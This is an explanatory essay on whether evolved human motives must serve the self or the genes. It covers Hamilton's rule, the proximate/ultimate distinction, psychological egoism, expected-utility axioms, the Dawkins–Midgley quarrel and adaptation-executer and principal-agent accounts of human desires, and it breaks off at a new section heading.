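# Evolved Goals and Reproductive Fitness: Whether Human Motives Must Serve the Self or the Genes, and What Follows for Utility-Maximising Models

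## Natural selection, motives and utility

Humans are products of natural selection, the process by which inherited traits spread when their bearers leave more offspring than others do. Philosophers of biology, psychologists and economists have long disagreed about whether it follows that people want only their own good, or only the spread of their genes. When a parent runs into a burning house to save a child, for example, a philosopher or psychologist will ask what the parent wants, which might be for the child to live or to avoid the grief of losing it. A biologist will ask why parents have such a desire when acting on it kills some of them. An economist will list the possible outcomes, assign them numbers that reflect the parent's preferences, and compare going in with staying out. All three questions can have correct answers at the same time, and people often disagree because they mistake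 an answer to one for an answer to another.

### Selection and relatives

Genes come in variants called alleles, which can alter an animal's traits, such as the thickness of its fur or its readiness to call out when a hawk appears. William FitzPatrick, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evolution of Altruism*, describes natural selection in terms of alleles. If carriers of one allele tend to have more offspring because of the trait it causes, both the allele and the trait become more common in the next generation, without any foresight guiding the process.

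An organism's reproductive fitness is its expected number of offspring, given its traits and environment. The actual number also depends on luck. A healthy, well-camouflaged animal that dies in a landslide before breeding leaves no offspring, but its fitness was not zero.

Helping others seems at first like a trait that natural selection should remove. Vervet monkeys give alarm calls when they see a predator, which draws attention to the caller. The puzzle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, is that a monkey that keeps quiet still hears the others' warnings but runs less risk, so quiet monkeys should on average leave more offspring until the callers disappear.

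The biologist William Hamilton published the best-known solution in 1964. An animal's close relatives are likely to carry copies of its alleles, so an allele can also spread by causing its carrier to help relatives reproduce. Biologists call this kin selection. To keep count of both routes, Hamilton defined inclusive fitness: an organism's own reproduction plus its effects on the reproduction of others, each multiplied by genetic relatedness. His rule gives the condition under which selection favours an allele for helping:

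r × b > c

Here c is the expected number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and b is the expected number the recipient gains. Relatedness, r, is the probability that two individuals share a given gene because both inherited it from a common ancestor. In a species like ours it is 1/2 between full siblings and between parent and child, 1/4 between grandparent and grandchild, and 1/8 between first cousins.

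Suppose an act reduces the helper's expected offspring by 1 and increases a full sibling's by 3. Then r × b is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the helper's loss of 1, so the allele spreads. Over a hundred such acts, helpers who carry the allele lose 100 offspring and their siblings gain 300. About half of those siblings have inherited the same allele, so carriers lose 100 offspring and gain 150. If the recipients were cousins, r × b would be only 3/8, and selection would work against the allele. For the allele to spread with the same loss to the helper, the act would have to give a cousin more than 8 extra offspring.

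The same arithmetic applies to the burning house. Suppose, with invented figures, that a parent who stays outside can expect two more children, and that attempting a rescue carries a one-in-ten risk of killing her. The attempt then reduces her expected number of future children by 0.2. Suppose also that it raises the child's chance of survival by 0.5, and that the child, if it grows up, can expect two children of its own. The benefit is 1, or 0.5 after weighting by the relatedness of one half. Since 0.5 exceeds 0.2, an allele that inclined parents to such rescues would spread. It would not spread if the risk to the parent were six in ten, because she would then lose 1.2 expected children.

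An allele "for" helping need only make helping somewhat more likely, and upbringing and culture may also influence the behaviour a great deal. Hamilton's rule rests on non-trivial assumptions, and biologists still argue about how widely inclusive fitness theory holds, although they broadly accept that kinship matters to the evolution of helping.

### Why a want exists and how it works

The parent outside the house does not make these calculations, and kin selection does not require her to. An animal does not even need to be able to recognise its relatives. Many birds feed whatever young they find in their nest. This habit spread because the young are usually their own, and cuckoos exploit it by laying their eggs in other birds' nests.

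The feeding habit therefore has two explanations. An evolutionary explanation gives the reason a trait spread. Here, birds that fed the young in their nests left more descendants. A proximate mechanism is the process in the organism that produces the behaviour, such as a reflex, an emotion or a desire. In the bird it is some response to chicks in the nest, and in the human parent it may be love, or terror at the thought of the child's death.

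The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr gave the distinction its classic form in *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961). He divided biology into functional biology, which deals with "How?" questions, and evolutionary biology, which deals with "Why?" questions. By "why" he meant the historical question "how come?", and he warned against reading it as "what for?" His example was a warbler in New Hampshire that started south on the night of 25 August. Warblers migrate because they eat insects and would starve there in winter, and because their species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes them respond to the right signals. A more immediate cause, such as the effect of shortening days on its hormones, prompted this bird to leave. It presumably had no thought of the coming winter.

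Mayr held that the two sorts of cause answer different questions and so do not compete. Fifty years later, *Cause and effect in biology revisited* found his account still widely accepted but linked it to current disputes, including one over the evolution of cooperation. In the burning house example, someone who explains the rescue by the parent's love need not disagree with someone who explains it by the reproductive success of loving parents.

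The same distinction limits what we can learn from whom people help. Burnstein, Crandall and Kitayama (1994), in *Some neo-Darwinian decision rules for altruism*, asked people whom they would help in imagined situations. Kinship counted for more in matters of life and death than in everyday favours, where participants chose the sick over the healthy and the poor over the wealthy. People thus said they would give kin extra weight when lives were at stake, roughly as Hamilton's rule predicts. But a person might put a brother first out of love, duty or dread of lifelong remorse, and the choice alone would not show which.

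Biologists, following Mayr, call evolutionary causes "ultimate". The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Proximate–Ultimate Distinction and Evolutionary Developmental biology* quotes his description of them as "causes that have a history", built into organisms over thousands of generations of selection. Philosophers use the same word for a desire that does not depend on any further desire. When a parent rescues her child, her "ultimate" desire in the philosophers' sense is therefore part of the "proximate" cause of the rescue in the biologists' sense. Confusing the two senses of "ultimate" can make it seem proven that the parent ultimately wants to spread her genes, when all that has been shown is that desires like hers became common because they helped to spread genes. Using "evolutionary explanation" for the biologists' sense and "terminal goal" for the philosophers' sense avoids this confusion.

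### Goals and two meanings of altruism

A terminal goal is something a person wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something a person wants only because she believes it leads to something else she wants. Suppose a parent looks for a wet blanket before entering a burning house to rescue her child. She wants the blanket so that she can get through the hall, and she wants to get through the hall so that she can reach the child's room. If a neighbour shouts that the child is already safe in the garden, she no longer wants the blanket or needs to get through the hall, which shows that both goals were instrumental.

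It is harder to say where the chain ends. The parent's terminal goal may be for the child to live, or it may be the parent's own peace of mind, with the child's life as a means to it. People can also want something both for itself and as a means, as when someone enjoys walking and also walks for her health. A person may be mistaken about her own terminal goals, so asking her does not settle what they are.

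The word "altruism" can refer to effects on reproduction or to goals, and Sober (2010) remarks in *Did evolution make us psychological egoists?* that the concept has "led a double life". Biological altruism is behaviour that raises another's reproductive fitness at a cost to the actor's own, whatever the motive. Psychological altruism is the view that some terminal goals are for the welfare of others, and an act is psychologically altruistic if it comes from such a goal. Psychological egoists deny that such acts exist.

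Either kind of altruism can occur without the other. Sterile worker ants have zero personal fitness, but they add greatly to the queen's by tending her larvae and defending the nest. This is an extreme case of biological altruism, yet the ants presumably have no intentions at all. Conversely, suppose an old man without children sits up at night with a dying friend because he wants her to be less afraid. If that is truly his terminal goal, he is a psychological altruist, even though his act doesn't change anyone's expected number of offspring.

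Whether an act is altruistic in the biological sense depends on the period over which one counts its effects on reproductive fitness. A vampire bat that has fed will give up some of its food by regurgitating blood for a companion that has not. If the companion returns the favour on a later night, the donor may have a net gain over its lifetime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on biological altruism recommends counting over the whole lifetime, and by that measure help that is later returned is not altruism. The parent's rescue may not qualify either, since a surviving child is part of the parent's own reproductive success, but this does not change the parent's motive.

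### What the expected-utility theorem states

Economists usually approach a risky choice like the parent's through a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Its raw material is a person's preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is any option that yields various outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four conditions, or axioms, on these preferences:

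- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, she finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, there is some gamble between A and C that she finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if she finds B at least as good as A, she also finds a given chance of B at least as good as the same chance of A, when the rest of the two lotteries is identical.

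Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if one can assign a number to each outcome, its utility, such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent whose choices fit this pattern.

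The encyclopedia's example is a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, we can find Bangkok's utility by offering her a lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff and raising the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, the lottery's expected utility is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, so Bangkok's utility is also 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Utilities of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would represent her preferences equally well, because Bangkok would still be three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on the scale. For the same reason, we cannot compare her utilities with another traveller's to find out who cares more about Bangkok.

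An economist could treat the burning house in the same way. Suppose that going in either saves both parent and child or kills both, and that the child is certain to die if the parent stays out. Both dying has a utility of 0, and both surviving has a utility of 1. If the parent would be indifferent between going in and staying out at a one-in-five chance of success, surviving alone has a utility of 0.2. When the real chance is seven in ten, going in has an expected utility of 0.7, which is higher than 0.2, so in the model she goes in. In a real fire, the parent isn't told the odds. Leonard Savage proved a further theorem for such cases in 1954, showing that suitable preferences yield both a utility function and a set of probabilities that represents the person's beliefs.

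The axioms are open to dispute, especially Independence. In a case that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, many people prefer $2,400 for sure to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Removing the 66% chance of $2,400 that both options share leaves a choice between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500. Many of the same people now prefer the chance of $2,500. No assignment of utilities fits both choices, yet the people who make them do not seem obviously irrational.

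The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* also describes two views of what a utility function is. Utility can be basic, so that it determines what a person should prefer, or preferences can be basic and utilities derived from them. If preferences are basic, the 0.2 in the parent's case summarises her choices and need not correspond to anything in her head.

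The case of the parent leaves three questions open. Can an evolved creature's goals concern only its own condition or its genes, or can they also concern a child's life, or even something that benefits nobody, such as the proof of a theorem? If some human goals are unselfish, how could natural selection, which favours whatever spreads genes, have produced them? And what do the answers mean for models that treat people as maximisers of expected utility?

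## What it means for a goal to be selfish or gene-centred

Suppose the parent goes into the burning house. If she does it to escape a lifetime of grief, her terminal goal is self-directed, because it concerns her own condition. If she wants her family line to continue, her goal is gene-directed. If she wants the child to live and do well, it is other-directed. A collector who runs into the same house to save a painting, without caring whether anyone will ever look at it, has an impersonal goal, because it doesn't concern anyone's welfare. Other-directed and impersonal goals are both world-directed, meaning that they concern something other than the agent's own condition or the spread of her genes.

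Psychological egoists accept that the parent wants the child to live, but they hold that this goal is only instrumental. May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, illustrates the view with a story about Abraham Lincoln, who was supposedly arguing that everyone is self-interested when he broke off to save some piglets from drowning. His companion thought the rescue refuted him. Lincoln answered that he would otherwise have had no peace of mind all day, so by his own account he saved the piglets as a means to his own comfort.

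A self-directed goal need not be selfish in the everyday sense. Few people would call someone selfish for wanting a nap that inconveniences nobody. A goal that isn't self-directed need not be altruistic either. A man might want his enemy ruined and be willing to sacrifice his own comfort to bring it about. An altruistic goal has to aim at what the agent sees as the other person's good.

Most people probably have goals of several kinds. Sesardic (1999), in *Altruism*, imagines choosing to play tennis instead of volunteering at his daughter's school. That choice makes him look like an egoist, but he would skip tennis to help if there were an emergency at the school. He cares about both all along, and the circumstances determine which concern prevails. Psychological egoism is false if even one person has one terminal goal that isn't self-directed.

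A goal that isn't selfish need not be altruistic. May borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a madman wants a chimpanzees' tea party to be held in a cathedral. He doesn't want it for the fun of watching, and might provide for it in his will. If he wants this for its own sake, psychological egoism is false, but psychological altruism could be false as well, because he doesn't want the tea party for anyone's benefit.

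Gene-directed goals also differ from self-directed ones. The moral philosopher Mary Midgley pointed out in *Gene-juggling* (1979) that dynastic ambition "may well conflict with self-interest". In the earlier burning-house example, which uses invented figures, a parent who wanted only to spread her genes would attempt the rescue at a one-in-ten risk of death but not at six in ten. A parent who cared only about her own survival would stay outside in both cases, and one who cared enough about the child would go in at either risk.

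### How a desire arises

In *The Ways of Altruism*, Piccinini and Schulz (2018) classify desires to help by what the desire is for and what sort of mechanism gave rise to it. They set aside help that involves no desire, such as that of a cow whose milk reflex supplies us with milk. They call a mechanism egoistic if selection favoured it only because it increased its bearer's reproductive success, and altruistic if selection favoured it at least partly because it increased that of others. A desire may also have neither origin. It could be a by-product of something else, or perhaps a habit, as when someone has helped a neighbour so often that she comes to want to.

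| Content of the desire | Altruistic mechanism | Egoistic mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Other-directed | Classical altruism: a parent's urge to soothe a crying baby | Non-classical altruism: a soldier's learned care for his comrades |
| Impersonal | Impersonal agency: joining a fight for the adventure | Impersonal agency, as on the left |
| Self-directed | Egoism: doing a favour in order to get one back | Egoism, as on the left |

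The two sorts of altruism differ in where the concern for others comes from. Evolution may have built the parent's brain so that the sound of a baby crying triggers an urge to comfort it. Soldiers instead learn to care about one another, because training and combat reward those who look after their comrades and punish those who do not. Learning from rewards probably evolved for the learner's own benefit, since even a solitary sea slug can do it. Yet a soldier who has learned to care wants his comrade to do well for the comrade's sake, unlike an egoist, who helps only because he calculates that it will spare him a punishment.

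The adventurer may protect his whole community without aiming to. He appears in both columns because Piccinini and Schulz define both impersonal agency and egoism by the content of the goal alone. They have no separate row for gene-directed goals, but a wish for many descendants, regardless of what happens to them, would presumably count as impersonal.

Piccinini and Schulz suggest that the matrix narrows the ethical gap between altruism and egoism, because an egoistic mechanism can produce an altruistic desire, though they concede that this needs more argument. It is hard to see why the history of a desire should count against it. They call a mechanism "egoistic" because of its past effects on reproduction, and a soldier who drags a wounded friend to safety need not care about those effects.

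### Hard cases

A parent usually wants her own child to flourish more than she wants children in general to. The word "my" in "my child" picks out whom she cares about, but she still wants that child's welfare. This is a reply to the egoist whom the philosopher Francis Hutcheson imagined in 1725, who objects that parents love only their own likeness in their children. Suppose a parent learns that the hospital mixed up two babies and the child she raised is not genetically hers. If she goes on wanting the same things for the child, her goal was not gene-directed. If she loses interest, the genetic tie must have mattered to her, though perhaps only as the reason for her concern and not as its object.

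Whether a goal is selfish also depends on how the person thinks of whoever she wants to benefit. May describes a man who sees somebody with burning hair and wants to help him, unaware that he is looking into a mirror. If helping "that man" is his terminal goal, the goal is other-directed, even though he is that man.

Posthumous fame is harder to classify. A poet who wants people to read her in two hundred years cannot be seeking pleasure in the outcome, because she will not be there to enjoy it. Her goal still concerns her own standing, and it is self-directed if standing after death is part of her condition. On May's definition, the answer depends on whether she regards such fame as a benefit to herself. Her desire is therefore evidence against the view that people want only pleasure, but weak evidence against egoism in general. If she would be just as happy for the poems to survive under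 another name, she wants something for the poems or their readers, and the goal is world-directed.

Someone who leaves money to protect a forest after her death may do so for the sake of the owls or future walkers, which makes her goal other-directed. If she wants the forest to survive whether or not anyone benefits, her goal is impersonal. An egoist might reply that she wants the pleasure of believing, while she is alive, that the forest is safe. But then a convincing lie about its future would satisfy her just as well, and many donors would reject the lie if offered it.

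A person can also want to be someone who helps. This desire is about her own character, even though it sounds altruistic. Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, observes that any desire about one's own desires is self-directed by definition, including an admirable person's wish that her concern for others be genuine. She may also have that concern. When a neighbour reaches an injured cyclist first, a woman will be disappointed if she wanted only to be the helper, but relieved if she wanted only the cyclist to be safe.

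### From selection to selfishness

The argument that evolved goals must be selfish runs as follows:

1. Natural selection retains traits that spread genes.
2. Human motives are products of natural selection.
3. So human motives exist because they spread genes.
4. So human motives aim at spreading genes, or at the agent's own advantage.

The first premise is roughly true. The second claims more than it seems to, because people also acquire desires through learning and culture, and some desires may be by-products that selection never favoured. But even if selection did shape every human motive, making the third statement true, the fourth would not follow.

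Thirst spread because animals that drank lived long enough to breed, but a thirsty animal wants water. May makes this point and quotes the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who called it the "biologist's fallacy" to infer what a person really wants from the success of her genes. Midgley writes that a robin driving intruders off its territory doesn't plan their starvation but "just wants the place clear".

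If the inference were valid, egoism would also be false. Selection favoured the desire for pleasure and the fear of pain because they helped to spread genes, so by the same reasoning every terminal goal would be gene-directed and nobody would want pleasure for its own sake. An egoist would need a further premise linking the spread of genes to the good of the individual who carries them, and kin selection shows that genes can spread through behaviour that harms that individual.

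The phrase "selfish gene", which the biologist Richard Dawkins made famous in his 1976 book of that name, makes it easy to confuse a gene's effects with a person's motives. *In Defence of Selfish Genes* (Dawkins, 1981) explains that mothers look after their young because genes that incline mothers to neglect infants tend to end up in dead infants. A gene that inclines mothers to care is "selfish" only in the sense that its effects preserve copies of it, and the mother herself may be devoted to her child. We therefore cannot infer the mother's motives from the gene's selfishness, or the reverse.

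We can still make the weaker claim that selection limits which inherited goals persist and towards whom animals express them. As Piccinini and Schulz put it, organisms that relied on a mechanism that systematically picks out maladaptive behaviour would eventually go extinct. Many animals help others roughly in proportion to how closely they are related. When helping reduces the helper's own reproduction, a concern that extended equally to every stranger would tend to lose ground to one that favoured offspring, mates and companions who return help.

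However, the limit applies to the reproductive effects of behaviour, and different goals can have the same effects. A father who wants his baby to be comfortable and one who wants the crying to stop may both get up at night. The limit is also loose. Whether helping benefits the helper's genes depends on relatedness, the chance of a return and how the group treats those who refuse, and no animal can work all of this out each time. Piccinini and Schulz argue that an organism can at best rely on a shortcut that works well enough most of the time, such as "help offspring in need". Such a shortcut can lead an animal to help without benefiting its genes, as when birds raise cuckoos. Goals that reduce reproduction only slightly, such as the wish to prove a theorem, may also persist for a long time.

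### The quarrel over *The Selfish Gene*

Some biologists have written as though the stronger argument were sound. In *The Economy of Nature and the Evolution of Sex* (1974), Michael Ghiselin wrote, "Scratch an 'altruist,' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed." Richard Alexander, in *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), described societies as "collections of individuals seeking their own self-interest". Alexander's remark is less clearly about motives, because he understood a person's interests mainly in terms of reproduction, including that of relatives. In that sense, a parent who dies for her children may be serving her "self-interest". Near the start of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins advised readers to "teach generosity and altruism, because we are born selfish".

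The philosopher J. L. Mackie discussed Dawkins's book in the journal *Philosophy* in 1978. He was interested in its model of imaginary birds that need others to groom them to survive. "Suckers" groom every bird, "cheats" accept grooming but never return it, and "grudgers" refuse only birds that have refused them before. Dawkins had concluded that suckers would die out and that grudgers might do best. According to Midgley, Mackie remarked that a grudger is "rather like you and me" and thought the model gave some support to Nietzsche's hostility to Christian morality.

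Midgley attacked both men the following year. She wrote that genes can no more be selfish than atoms can be jealous, and she took Dawkins's central claim to be that human emotional nature is exclusively self-interested. She thought animal behaviour contradicted this. Most animal altruism, she argued, is care for the young, who in most species never repay it, and social animals help one another out of affection rather than because they expect a return.

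Dawkins replied that he had made no such claim. He had defined altruism and selfishness as biologists usually do, by the effects of behaviour and not its motives. An oak tree would be altruistic in this sense if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so left more light for nearby saplings. He doubted that human emotional nature is fundamentally selfish. He also denied that animals which trade favours have to calculate. Large fish let small "cleaner" fish pick parasites from their mouths and then leave uneaten. Because both kinds of fish return to the same spot, a large fish gains more from the next cleaning than from eating the cleaner. Biologists can calculate this gain without assuming that the fish do. A later article, *Misunderstanding Richard Dawkins*, also rejected Midgley's reading, arguing that Dawkins's definition was explicitly about behaviour.

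Midgley's reply, *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism* (1983), apologised for her tone but kept her objections. She acknowledged that Mackie had drawn only modest conclusions and had avoided psychological egoism. She now objected mainly to Dawkins's choice of the word "selfish". Physicists can speak of the "charm" of quarks, she argued, because nobody will take the word in its ordinary sense, but sentences about selfishness make sense as remarks about motives. Dawkins had written of "ruthless selfishness" two pages before defining the term. She also asked how a book that was not about motives could have a moral about being born selfish.

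Dawkins was right about the theory, since nothing in it implies that people have selfish goals. But Midgley had good reason to object to the sentence about being born selfish. If "selfish" has its ordinary meaning, the sentence is a claim about motives that the theory does not support. If it has the behavioural meaning, the sentence fits badly with the book's many examples of animals that help others to their own disadvantage. May reports that Dawkins asked readers in a later edition to ignore such "rogue" sentences.

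Midgley also went further than her evidence allowed. She argued that kin selection refutes psychological egoism, because creatures built to pursue only their own safety and advantage would have died out once their young needed long care. Her argument rules out parents who always put their own survival first, but not parents who look after their children for the sake of their own pleasure, which is still a self-directed terminal goal.

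### Whether satisfaction makes every desire selfish

Another argument for egoism does not depend on evolution. When people act on purpose, they act on their own desires, and getting what they want usually pleases them, so it can seem that they always act for their own satisfaction. Joseph Butler, an Anglican clergyman and later a bishop, answered this argument in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). If every desire counts as self-love merely because it belongs to the person who has it, he wrote, then "no creature whatever can possibly act but merely from self-love". But we would still need words to distinguish a man who calmly pursues his own advantage from one who ruins himself for a friend or for revenge. Egoism of this kind is true by definition. As Sesardic notes, it cuts the debate short, and we learn nothing from it about people's motives.

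May identifies two confusions in the argument. The first is between having a desire and being its object. The parent has the desire, but its object is the child's life. The second is between two senses of "satisfaction". A desire is satisfied when the thing desired happens, whereas a person is satisfied when she feels pleased. Suppose the parent pushes the child out of a window and dies before she can see that he is safe. Her desire is satisfied, although she never feels any satisfaction.

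Butler also made an argument that Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson later named "Butler's stone". He said people enjoy eating food but not swallowing stones because they have an appetite for food and none for stones. He inferred that their pleasure depends on a prior desire for something other than pleasure, and concluded that people do not desire pleasure alone.

Sober and Wilson raised two objections to Butler's argument. Some pleasures, such as the taste of sugar, need no prior desire. More importantly, a person might want food because she wants pleasure, then eat and feel pleased. Butler's observation fits that sequence as well as it fits his own account. But it does show that pleasure after an act doesn't prove the person acted for the pleasure. Piccinini and Schulz make the same point about empathy. If helping out of concern for someone makes the helper feel better, the feeling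 may be a by-product rather than her motive.

Brunero defends Butler by distinguishing two ways a desire can lead to a reward. Alice wants her father to be healthy because she believes his health will make her mother happy, so she treats his health as a means. Barry also wants his father to be healthy, and having this desire gives him a warm feeling, but he isn't treating anything as a means to that feeling and may never have noticed the effect. The fact that his desire causes a reward doesn't show whether he has it for the sake of the reward.

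Sober and Wilson compared people who enjoy helping to a heroin addict who helps others only because he gets heroin in return. The addict is clearly not an altruist, and they thought someone "hooked" on the pleasure of helping was no different. On Brunero's account, the addict resembles Alice because he helps in the belief that it will get him the drug. An egoist might say the same of Barry by arguing that he also wants his concern for his father to bring him warm feelings. But a desire about one's own desires is self-directed by definition. If such desires determined whether someone was an altruist, nobody could count as one, and psychologists and biologists would have nothing left to find out.

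This refutes the inference from "it made him feel good" to "he did it to feel good", but not Lincoln's explanation. Lincoln claimed he saved the piglets because he expected to feel bad otherwise. That expectation is an ordinary belief about means and ends, like Alice's, and requires no desire about his desires. Brunero thinks people with such beliefs would be odd, but they are not obviously rare. If Lincoln wanted only peace of mind, he should have been equally content to leave the pigs in the water and take a drug that made him forget them.

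## Why people do not simply want to reproduce

Hardly anybody seems to aim at spreading their genes, and many people take trouble to avoid having children. This is puzzling because a creature that chose every act to spread its genes might be expected to outbreed rivals that spend time on music or revenge. Evolutionary psychologists and economists give similar explanations. They argue that animals inherit many separate desires that led to reproduction in past conditions, and act on these desires whether or not doing so still leads to reproduction.

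### Executing adaptations

An adaptation is a trait that selection built up because it solved a problem for an organism's ancestors, such as finding food or avoiding predators. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, gave the explanation its best-known wording: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An adaptation executer runs the mechanisms it has inherited without trying to spread its genes, whereas a fitness maximiser would work out which of the available acts would most increase its fitness.

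People's tastes in food do not track their reproductive fitness. If they did, as LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. The liking for sugar and fat spread when calories were scarce, and it persists where calories are cheap.

Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that an animal could not use fitness to guide its actions, because it cannot observe an act's effect on its fitness when it acts. If a six-month-old infant's body devotes 12% of its metabolic activity to the immune system instead of 14%, the difference may affect the person's reproduction at age 42, but nothing the infant can detect reveals this. Fitness is also relative, so the infant would need to know how every alternative would have turned out. No individual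 can make that comparison, which happens over generations as the designs that do better on average become more common.

An animal can detect only cues that used to accompany reproductive success, such as sweetness, relief from pain or sexual arousal. People plan a great deal to obtain these cues. Some steal to buy opiates, and some buy erotica instead of looking for a mate. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that if humans maximise anything, they are "ancestral-environment fitness-cue maximizers".

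The same article describes goals that concern the outside world, so that phrase should not be taken to mean that people want only pleasant sensations, which would bring back egoism. A vindictive person, for example, may want to injure whoever wronged him. Vindictiveness probably spread because it deterred others from doing wrong, but the vindictive person need not be thinking of deterrence, even unconsciously. If he wants the injury for its own sake, his goal is neither self-directed nor gene-directed.

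The anthropologist Donald Symons defended the same position by distinguishing adaptations from adaptive traits. *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (Symons, 1990) defines a trait as an adaptation if selection designed it for some function in the past, and as adaptive if it promotes reproduction now. The human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it is still adaptive. Symons also cites a study of the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had only recently encountered tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back the same day, for a supply that lasted twelve hours. Smoking damaged their health, and heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods. Since Efe men with more goods were more likely to obtain wives, smoking probably reduced their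 reproduction too. Symons did not see this as a problem for evolutionary theory, because the drugs act on brain mechanisms that evolved without them.

Some researchers had suggested that a single rule, such as "maximise the number of offspring you rear to maturity", lies behind all the variety of human societies. Symons replied that a mind with only this rule would be like a chess program that consisted only of the instruction "win", which is no help in choosing a move. The comparison shows that a goal is useless without knowledge of how to reach it. Symons also made the stronger claim that a general fitness maximiser is impossible even in theory, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because a creature might have both the goal and the knowledge.

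### Why selection did not install the goal

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that a creature could in principle care only about inclusive fitness, and he imagines such beings in *Thou Art Godshatter*. They would eat because they had reasoned that food is necessary for reproduction, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets became harmful. Grandmothers would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once they became a net drain on the family. A creature that wants to reproduce, and knows that it can't if it starves, will eat even without a separate drive to do so. This answers the common objection that it would starve.

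He attributes the absence of such beings to evolutionary history. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any could reason about distant consequences. Fruit tastes good, so a child or an ape only has to work out how to get more. Neither has to predict that eating fruit in autumn will build up fat that keeps it alive through the winter to mate in spring. Selection could act on such rewards because animals that found the right things rewarding left more descendants.

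When the ancestors of humans became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding. This required a fairly small change to the brain. Replacing the old rewards with the single goal of maximising fitness would have required rebuilding the whole system and adding knowledge about what promotes fitness. Nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and a creature that tried to maximise it without understanding, for example, why animals return favours would have done badly. Selection works through small changes that must each be useful immediately, so it could not produce the redesign that a human engineer might have chosen.

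This account of human evolution is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can observe the brains in question. It does explain why human desires are so varied. Yudkowsky lists sugar, sex, status, song, love of one's children and learning for its own sake. Some of these are self-directed goals and some look world-directed, and his argument doesn't require them to be all of one kind.

### The principal and the agent

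Economists explain the same pattern with a model of delegation, which Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, credit to the economist Ken Binmore. A principal needs a job done, and an agent does it. For example, the owner of a firm is a principal and the manager is an agent. The owner cannot watch everything the manager does and knows far less about the firm's daily business, so the owner offers a contract that rewards good results and leaves many decisions to the manager. In the biological version, evolution is the principal and the organism is the agent. The organism's desires take the place of the contract, and it has those desires because ancestors with other desires left fewer descendants.

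A person and her genes each carry information that the other lacks. A forager can find out where the berries are this week, but her genes can't record this because it goes out of date long before selection could act on it. But she can't easily find out what a poor diet will do to her fertility over many years. Her inherited tastes are a better guide to that, because they reflect how generations of ancestors fared on different foods.

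Robson and Robalino put this into a model. A forager divides her time among several foods and chooses a place to look for each one. Let π₁ be the share of her time that she spends on the first food, and p₁ the chance of finding a unit of it per period at the place she has chosen. If she searches often enough, luck averages out and she obtains that food at the rate π₁p₁. Her offspring then arrive at the rate

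λ(π₁p₁, π₂p₂, …)

where λ is a function that increases with the supply of each food. If the chances of finding food stayed the same for long enough, selection could build in the entire solution, including where to go and how long to stay. If they change too quickly for that, the best arrangement is for the forager to have λ as her utility function. She then wants the foods in the proportions that favour reproduction, and uses her own knowledge to get them.

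Suppose a forager's fertility depends on the amount of fish she eats multiplied by the amount of roots, so that neither food is any use without the other. Her chance of catching a fish is 0.6 at the lake and 0.3 at the stream (these figures are invented). If she wants both foods in this way, she will spend half her time on each and will fish at the lake. If the lake dries up, she will move to the stream, whereas an animal born with a fixed habit of fishing at the lake would get no fish.

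The forager in this model wants food, and she need not care about offspring. This is puzzling, because food matters to selection only as a means to offspring. Why not have her watch how many offspring each way of life produces, and choose accordingly? Robson and Robalino answer that she would have too few offspring to learn from. In a population of constant size, each couple has two on average. They illustrate the problem with two options:

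| Option | Chance of 1 offspring | Chance of 2 offspring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 |

An animal that doesn't know which option is better tries each one once, then sticks with the one that gave more offspring. If they gave the same number, it chooses at random. The chance that A gives two and B gives one is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The chance of a tie is also 4/9, and the animal picks A in half of those cases. It therefore settles on A with a probability of 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3, and through bad luck settles on B, the worse option, with a probability of 1/3.

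After committing itself, this animal has on average 2/3 × 5/3 + 1/3 × 4/3 = 14/9 offspring. An animal born with a preference for A always chooses A and averages 5/3, or 15/9. If the two types reproduce asexually and start out equally common, this difference compounds, and after ten generations those born preferring A will be about twice as numerous. The preference needn't have anything to do with offspring; if A is a diet with more fat, a liking for fat is enough.

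### When a desire for offspring would do better

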